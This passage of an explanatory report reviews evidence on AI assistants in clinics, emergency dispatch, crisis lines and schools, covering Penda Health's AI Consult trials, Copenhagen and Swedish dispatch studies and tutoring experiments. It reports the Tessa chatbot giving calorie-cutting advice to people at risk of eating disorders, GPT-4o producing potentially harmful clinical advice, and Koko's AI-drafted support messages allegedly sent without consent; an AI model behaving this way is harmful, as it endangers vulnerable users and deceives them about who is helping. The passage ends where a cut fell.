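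Doctors in the paediatric trial missed 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviation expansions. A hospital could prevent many of these errors without relying on a reviewer by having the software take expansions from a fixed local list and leave ambiguous abbreviations as the doctor wrote them.

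## One clinical assistant, from first version to randomised trial

AI Consult, used in the Kenyan clinics, is probably the best-documented AI assistant in routine care. Researchers have published studies of its first version and its redesign, a large comparison of clinicians with and without it, and a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes.

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and diagnoses and prescribes independently. In 2019 Penda began adding rule-based reminders for common conditions to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda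 was also working on quality in other ways. The reminders could not help with conditions that nobody had written rules for.

### A button that clinicians had to press

Version 1 arrived in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. The software sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displayed the reply.

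Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 replies a five, 21 a four and 14 a three, and one visit had too little documentation to judge. Finding no harmful advice helped persuade Penda to develop the tool further.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review with less reassuring results. A panel of physicians assessed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, an audit of 99 replies would find no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, and the panel read only the most detailed type of advice.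 It rated 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns, but many of those were judgement calls, and one physician contributed ten of them. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

Even taken at face value, Penda's audit could not rule out harmful advice in about 3% of replies. At the rate the clinics were using the assistant by September 2024, that would be roughly 14 visits a day.

The panel also found that clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115). The tool's advice reduced the danger in only 22% of the visits where the clinician's original note had raised a safety concern (118 of 547). This difference may reflect how easy the advice was to follow rather than a preference for bad advice. Most of the major concerns involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the note. A clinician could follow that advice by doing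 nothing, while good advice usually meant changing a decision.

Korom and colleagues say clinicians used version 1 in about 60% of visits. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from system logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaged 21.7%. Seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September, so the 60% figure may describe the clinics that used it most or a later month.

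Clinicians told Obong'o's team that they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Slow internet connections and suggestions of drugs not sold in Kenya also discouraged them from using it. Consulting the tool only for hard cases can leave mistakes uncaught, because a clinician who has missed something usually doesn't know it and so has no reason to ask for advice.

### Checking every visit

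Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

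Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

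Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the software's checks right. At first the software checked the record only when the patient was about to leave for another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Penda moved the checks earlier, to when the clinician leaves each part of the record.

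That change created a new fault. If a red alert about the previous step appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the notes and raised another red alert because they were incomplete. Testers could get stuck in a cycle of these pop-ups until engineers changed the software to ignore such clicks.

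The thresholds for red alerts were also too strict. Penda set them by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Early versions raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed the clinics' work too much. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

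Smaller choices mattered too. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case an alert was still coming.

Other problems appeared only in live clinics. When Penda's staff shadowed clinicians, they found that responses had become very slow because so many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicines when the software flagged a problem with them. Although the tool had been built around the clinic's workflow, Penda had to coach these clinicians to write during the visit, which was a major change for some of them.

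### The first comparison

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently, checking their visits and storing its responses without showing them. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579.

In the first month, an induction period, clinicians received training but little further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was red. Both groups started at 35% to 40%, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed little.

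Penda then began to promote the tool actively. Respected colleagues coached clinicians every week, and managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed how it ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

To measure quality, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results use data from after the induction period.

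| Type of error | Reduction during induction | Reduction afterwards (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6%, inconclusive | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4%, inconclusive | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In absolute terms, these figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% without it and 29% with it. The tool apparently prevented some errors, but most remained.

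The colours only roughly indicated where the errors were. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment response was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, the error rate was about the same for every colour. A clinician who takes the green tick as approval will therefore be wrong fairly often, much like the breast-screening readers who were reassured when the AI flagged nothing.

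All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI, which presented the rollout as "an early template" for others, paid for the study, chose the physician reviewers and took part in the analysis. Random allocation and blinded review limit how far these interests could have affected the results. But the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written, so a clinician who gave the same care but recorded more of it would appear to make fewer errors. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two physicians who read the same note also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

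The median visit took 16.4 minutes of the clinician's attention with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Some clinicians complained about alerts that misjudged the situation. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

### Learning from the alerts, or learning to avoid them

Clinicians with the tool also seemed to make better decisions before it gave them any advice. The share of visits in which the tool's first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If so, AI Consult strengthened clinicians' own skills, which AI is feared to weaken in colonoscopy.

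That is plausible, since a red alert gives a reason and a correction right after the mistake, whereas the markers in the Norwegian trial only pointed to a polyp. But clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid alerts, and they had a motive because Penda was ranking them on red alerts at the time. Treatment improved as well as history-taking, so fuller notes probably don't explain all of the improvement. The study did not test whether clinicians kept the skill, which would require switching the tool off and reviewing their unaided work.

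Two deaths in Penda's safety reports show that a good alert does not ensure that a clinician acts on it. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software was running silently and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the other group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen. Pop-ups did not appear reliably that early in the induction period, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable. They found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

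Patients reported similar results in the two groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Even so, Robert Korom of Penda told Time that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda".

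### The randomised trial

A more independent test began four days after the first comparison ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

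The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool before adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, and 0.77 times as high after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

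The two figures can show opposite effects because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure counts.

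| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 16 of 401 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Both together | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) | 24 of 986 (2.4%) |

In this example, patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but worse with it overall. This is because failures are more common at Zimmerman with or without the tool, and most patients treated with the tool were there. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing clinicians within the same clinic.

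Something similar probably happened in the trial, so the adjusted figure is the better guide. It is still imprecise because it is based on only 196 failures, and its interval ranges from cutting the odds of failure by almost half to raising them slightly. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, adding that it was not statistically significant. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so they are not 14 independent results.

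The trial also gives limited reassurance about safety. With the tool, 14 patients were later admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 without it, and reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but later warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### Better notes, unchanged prescribing

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for completeness. All three differences were far too large to attribute to chance.

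The trial found no clear change in prescribing, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. The odds of correct antibiotic use were 0.86 times as high with the tool as without it, but this estimate is based on only 315 patients and its interval runs from 0.48 to 1.55. The interval is wider still for malaria drugs, which clinicians prescribed to only 59 patients.

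Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, possibly because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. The researchers found this saving in an analysis they added after the trial. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and supporting the tool.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

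The panel judged that 716 of the clinicians' responses (71.6%) were not justified. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. Most of these probably involved taking one suggestion, such as an extra test, and leaving out another.

Unlike older drug alerts, which doctors usually override for good reasons, this advice was mostly sound, yet clinicians left much of it unused. But the panel worked from the records, and a busy clinician may not have written down that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong, so some of the ignored advice may have been correct but not worth acting on.

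The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green tick to a visit that needed a red alert.

### Why patients may not have benefited

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calling the results "reassuring but also sobering". The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only gives advice. Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit, but that is not evidence that one exists.

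Any benefit could be small because most of these patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the first comparison, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of patients reached by phone were not feeling better. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they got the drug they had hoped for. If a tool leads clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, more patients might come back unsatisfied, and the trial could count some of those return visits as failures.

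Partial uptake probably also limited the tool's effect. During the induction period of the first comparison, when clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, treatment errors hardly fell. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. More coaching might have produced a larger effect, though pressure to comply would also lead clinicians to follow more of the tool's unsafe advice.

The control group may have benefited from the tool too. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Version 1 had been available across the network in 2024. Unless the two studies allocated clinicians in the same way, many in the control group had also been using version 2 until a few days before the trial. If control clinicians retained anything they had learned from the tool, the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

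GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would presumably catch more of the errors that received a green tick. It would help less in cases where clinicians didn't act on sound advice. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice from a slower model could arrive after the clinician had made a decision.

Fourteen days was probably too short to see some benefits. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the follow-up calls could have recorded a success. Treatment for high blood pressure prevents harm over years, but longer follow-up would be unlikely to show a benefit there, because clinicians with the tool were no more likely to start treatment. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% among clinicians without the tool.

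The most worrying possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, 2026) tested this by having physicians at the clinic evaluate and treat the same patients as the health workers. After feedback from a language model, the health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who later read a subset of the notes preferred the assisted plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory results were mixed. Assistance led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia, with no significant increase in the number of cases found.

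The trial at Penda had no second examination of this kind, so although its panel found that the plans read better, it could not tell whether they suited the patients better.

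## Crisis lines and emergency call rooms

The researchers in Kenya could phone patients two weeks after a visit because clinic staff knew who they were, but crisis line counsellors often don't know the name of the person they are helping. The whole service may be one conversation, with no second appointment to correct a mistake, and the counsellor rarely finds out what happened afterwards. The person can also leave at any moment, so a reply that sounds insincere may end the contact even if its content is good.

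Dispatchers in emergency call rooms have even less time, and they have to work from a caller's description, often of somebody else. But an ambulance crew soon sees the patient, and medical records can show what was wrong, so an AI assistant is much easier to test in a call room than on a crisis line. Even so, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only two randomised trials among 18 studies published since 2021.

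### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes. Many callers will start them only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that software from the company Corti could spot 95% of arrests, compared with 73% for Copenhagen's dispatchers.

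Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested machine-learning software on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. It flagged the call if the estimate passed a threshold. The software showed an alert on the dispatcher's screen for a random half of the flagged calls and only recorded the alert for the rest.

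The model performed well on its own, though not as well as early publicity suggested. Across 169,049 calls, it recognized 85.0% of the cardiac arrests later confirmed by a national register, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But seeing the model's alerts made little difference to the dispatchers' performance.

| Flagged calls with a confirmed arrest | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
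| Number of calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Why the alerts added so little

The trial's selection of calls explains much of this result. The dispatchers' 77.5% covers every confirmed arrest, but the trial could randomise only calls that the model had flagged. On those calls, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without help. Arrests that are easy for the software to detect are usually easy for a trained nurse to recognise too. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. Dispatchers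 missed 22 arrests with the alerts and 32 without them. That could be a real reduction of about a quarter, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

The model and the dispatchers both rely on what the caller tells them. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis of the software's errors, in which missed cardiac arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. Any of these could also mislead a dispatcher.

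The alerts could have saved time, since the model flagged cardiac arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them. But the gap was almost the same (22 seconds) when the alert was hidden. Dispatchers apparently kept questioning the caller until they were sure, which was reasonable because 82% of the alerts they saw were false. The number of alerts was probably not the problem, as there were only about five a day across the whole call room. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software also didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not see which of the caller's words had triggered the alert. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained dispatchers more.

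If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, which seems reasonable for a condition that kills in minutes. On a busy night, though, another patient might need one of those ambulances. The trial also did not measure whether survival changed.

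Copenhagen began using the software in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial was published, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). The decision is defensible if the alerts do little harm, but the trial gave no good evidence that they would help.

### One ambulance and two patients

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Sweden, where software helped dispatchers with the narrower decision of which low-priority patient to send an ambulance to first. The trial covered 1,245 occasions at two dispatch centres when an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen, and on a random half of the occasions the software marked the patient with the highest estimated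 risk. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose where to send the ambulance.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst or tied for worst. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so even nurses find it hard to rank these patients by phone.

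The result is fragile. Some vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with a statistical method that uses random numbers. They report that changing the random seed can turn the result from significant to non-significant. They also stopped the study before reaching the planned 1,500 occasions because it had to go into a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high.

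The Swedish dispatchers did use the advice. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the score, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't. Several differences from Copenhagen could explain this. The Swedish dispatchers requested the score when they had to make a decision, and it identified one of the patients they were choosing between. The Copenhagen alert appeared in the middle of a conversation without being requested and was usually wrong. The stakes in Sweden were also lower, because nurses had already judged that none of these patients needed lights and sirens.

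Staff can disrupt a trial because they want the tool, as well as because they resent it. Some dispatchers seem to have wanted the score enough to work around the randomisation. The researchers had foreseen this and programmed the software to give the same set of patients the same allocation each time, but adding another patient could produce a new allocation. They discarded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher had run another one before sending an ambulance. Of the 350, 200 had started in the group without the score, compared with the 175 expected from an even split.

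### More contacts than counsellors

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American crisis centres. It received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats from July 2022 to September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Monthly calls rose by 87% over that period and monthly texts by 260%. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the number of contacts as of March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

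People who phone usually get through quickly, and the average wait never exceeded 39 seconds in any month. Text and chat are less reliable. In the worst month for texts, the average wait was more than 12 minutes. In the worst month for chats, about 30% ended before a counsellor answered, though some of those people may have changed their minds or lost their connection.

Hiring more counsellors is difficult. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO selected for interviews described problems with recruiting and keeping staff. The work is stressful, the pay is often uncompetitive and the job includes night shifts. One state reported both high turnover and lengthy training.

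The best argument for giving crisis counsellors an assistant is that it could help them reach people who now give up waiting. Long text conversations delay the next person in the queue, and software could shorten them by helping counsellors write faster. Some who give up may turn to a general chatbot instead. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

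### Suggested empathy

The best-known experiment on live writing help involved volunteers, not crisis counsellors. Sharma and colleagues (2023) built HAILEY, a program for people who answer posts on TalkLife, a peer-support app. HAILEY suggests sentences to add or replace in a supporter's draft reply, and the supporter can accept, edit or ignore them. *Human–AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 300 supporters, in which replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6% higher for empathy. The gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found it difficult to give support.

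Those scores measure the wording of the replies. They don't show whether the people who asked for help felt better, or whether they would have felt differently about the replies if they had known how the supporters wrote them.

Koko, another peer-support platform, used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft messages to people seeking help. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He said they rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people had written alone, but that the messages stopped working once recipients learned a machine had helped write them. Koko withdrew the feature.

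*When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) says that Koko used AI in messages to help-seekers without their informed consent, which caused a public outcry. Morris disputed that Koko had hidden the AI from its users. His account of the ratings is informal and not based on a controlled comparison. But if he was right, the messages were better only for people who didn't know about the AI, so Koko could not have disclosed the AI and kept the benefit.

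In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and "automated technology" could mean anything from a chatbot to a program that sorts the queue. Still, deterring even a small share of suicidal people could easily do more harm than better wording would prevent. Hiding the technology wouldn't solve the problem, because people who found out later might trust the service even less.

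Ordinary consent procedures don't fit crisis contacts well, since someone in acute distress can't be expected to study the terms of service. A crisis line could instead say in one sentence what its software does and offer a counsellor who works without it. It could also publish its policy on such software so that people choosing a line in advance can read it. Trans Lifeline, for example, states that people always lead its support and that machine learning does not shape it.

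### What crisis lines use

Crisis lines have mostly kept generative AI out of conversations. Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and training, while human counsellors handle every conversation. On such platforms, software scans messages for words and phrases that may indicate high risk so that counsellors can answer those people sooner. If the software underestimates someone's risk, that person may wait longer, which matters most when the queue is long.

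Volunteers at Crisis Text Line told Neville that they used ChatGPT, an unapproved tool, to proofread their messages or look up what to say. One described picking a point or two from its answer, adding an idea and sending the result. Another pasted in parts of real conversations. The platform already offers counsellors material that experts have checked, so both volunteers gave up that safeguard, and the second also gave up the privacy of the person seeking help. Neville doesn't estimate how common this is. Like the doctor at Monument Health, the volunteers may have found the outside tool quicker or more useful than the approved one.

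Consent also covers what happens to a conversation after it ends. In 2022, reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit spin-off developing customer-service software. Crisis Text Line planned to use its share of the profits to fund its work. It ended the arrangement after a public backlash.

### Practice callers and recorded calls

Training is the least risky use, because the person in crisis is simulated. In *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*, Hepburn interviewed Sam Dorison, co-founder of ReflexAI. The company makes simulated callers with different histories and levels of willingness to talk. Dorison said that more than 20 centres on the 988 crisis line use its products, and that trainees at the Veterans Crisis Line go through about 16 simulations. Without them, trainees practise on each other or on experienced counsellors, who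 then can't answer real calls.

Dorison also said that trainees who completed at least eight simulations were 18% more effective at risk assessment and 16% better at building trust and showing empathy. These are the company's figures, from work with one centre. If trainees could choose how many simulations to do, the keener ones may have done more, which could help explain the difference. A simulated caller who opens up too easily could teach bad habits, though a trainer has time to correct them.

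Software can also review calls after they end. WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* describes a $2.1 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health to Lyssn, a technology company, and Protocall, which answers calls for hundreds of organisations, including some calls to 988. Lyssn's software was to assess from recordings whether the counsellor had asked about suicidal thoughts and past suicidal behaviour, shown empathy and kept the caller engaged. A volunteer counsellor told WKBW that the software had a place but could not fully replace human review.

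A mistaken score does less immediate harm than a mistaken alert, since the call is over and a supervisor can listen to the recording. But the scores only measure how counsellors handle calls, not whether the caller was safe the next day. Counsellors who know what the software counts might also work through the questions mechanically, much as Penda's clinicians had reason to write notes that avoided red alerts.

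Stephen O'Connor, who runs the institute's suicide prevention research programme, said that callers "won't even know that this technology is being used". He meant to reassure people that the software would not affect the conversation, but a caller who believed the call was between two people could equally object to not knowing.

### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, falls outside the definition of an assistant because it dealt with users directly, without a member of staff involved. It offered dieting advice, which shows what can happen when an organisation removes that person. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account.

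Researchers led in part by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, built Tessa with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). The version they tested was rule-based, so it could choose only from a limited set of replies that people had written beforehand. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," Fitzsimmons-Craft said. The team had decided that AI was not ready for these users.

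Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, as part of what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". Tessa could now write replies that no expert had seen. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be partly right, since a contract can permit upgrades in general without the client knowing what a particular one does.

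There were warnings before the public failure. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from the scripted replies, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it. Thompson said she did not know what incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen the new feature's output months before its leaders say they learned of it.

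Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its human helpline after more than 20 years. In an email on 31 March 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology", and named Tessa. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the closure came after helpline employees voted to unionise, and that the chatbot replaced them. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection, though her email had understandably given people a different impression.

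In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and suggested buying skin calipers to measure body fat. For someone with an eating disorder, this advice encourages the illness. A general check for dangerous content might well have let it through, because much of it could have come from an ordinary diet leaflet.

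NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. She had been testing the chatbot, so the screenshots can't show how many people in need had received similar advice. The researchers couldn't determine that from their tests either, because they had tested a different program.

London's ambulance service could go back to paper when its dispatch software failed in 1992, but NEDA was already dismantling the helpline that people had used before the chatbot. The helpline had served tens of thousands of people a year. When Ostroff asked what NEDA would now do for them, Thompson pointed to an online screening tool, a map of resources and programmes still in development. NEDA took a day to turn off the chatbot and would have needed far longer to recruit and train a new team of counsellors.

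## Tutoring and student monitoring in schools

Schools, unlike crisis lines, know who their students are and test them regularly, so researchers can find out fairly quickly whether an AI tutor helps. Schools also use AI to scan students' writing for signs of suicide or violence, but there is much less evidence about this monitoring. Students learn less with a bad tutor, often without anyone noticing, whereas a mistaken alert can send police to a child's home.

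### Better practice, worse exams

A student who does homework with AI can get more answers right and still learn less, because working out an answer is part of how students learn. Homework scores can't measure this learning when the AI contributes to them, so researchers have to test the student without the AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with "GPT Tutor", which gave hints without giving away the answer, and the rest without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who practised without AI.

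| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the AI as a "crutch". They also seem not to have noticed, since Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that students who had AI help, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

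GPT Tutor, the hint-only version usually presented as the solution, avoided most of the harm. Its students solved more than twice as many practice problems as students who worked alone, but learned no more than they did. A school that tracked only practice scores would have considered both versions successful, especially GPT Tutor.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar gap in a course on mathematical proofs. The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get early access to an AI support system and 78 to wait for it. The early group handed in better homework, but on a midterm exam without AI they averaged 69.95, compared with 71.52 for the waiting group. After adjustment for an earlier midterm, the waiting group's advantage was 2.47 points, with an interval from -0.66 to 5.60, so it could be due to chance. This pattern closely resembles that of the Norwegian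 trainees, who found more polyps only while the AI was on.

### Advice for the tutor

An AI assistant can also advise a human tutor without interacting with the student. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a program that suggests what tutors might say next during a live session. Students whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the session's topic. The gains were largest among students of the least experienced tutors. The program cost about $20 per tutor a year. Tutors complained that some suggestions used language unsuited to the child's grade.

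This arrangement has a safety advantage because the student can't ask the AI for the answer and an adult reads every suggestion first. The benefit may be small, though. The researchers estimated that a full year with the program might raise scores on a standard test by 0.024 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is rough because the trial did not set out to measure year-end scores.

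In a similar British trial, an expert tutor checked AI-drafted messages before they went to students, who did at least as well as those taught by humans alone. The platform presented the tutor to students as human, which raises the same disclosure question as Koko's messages.

### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

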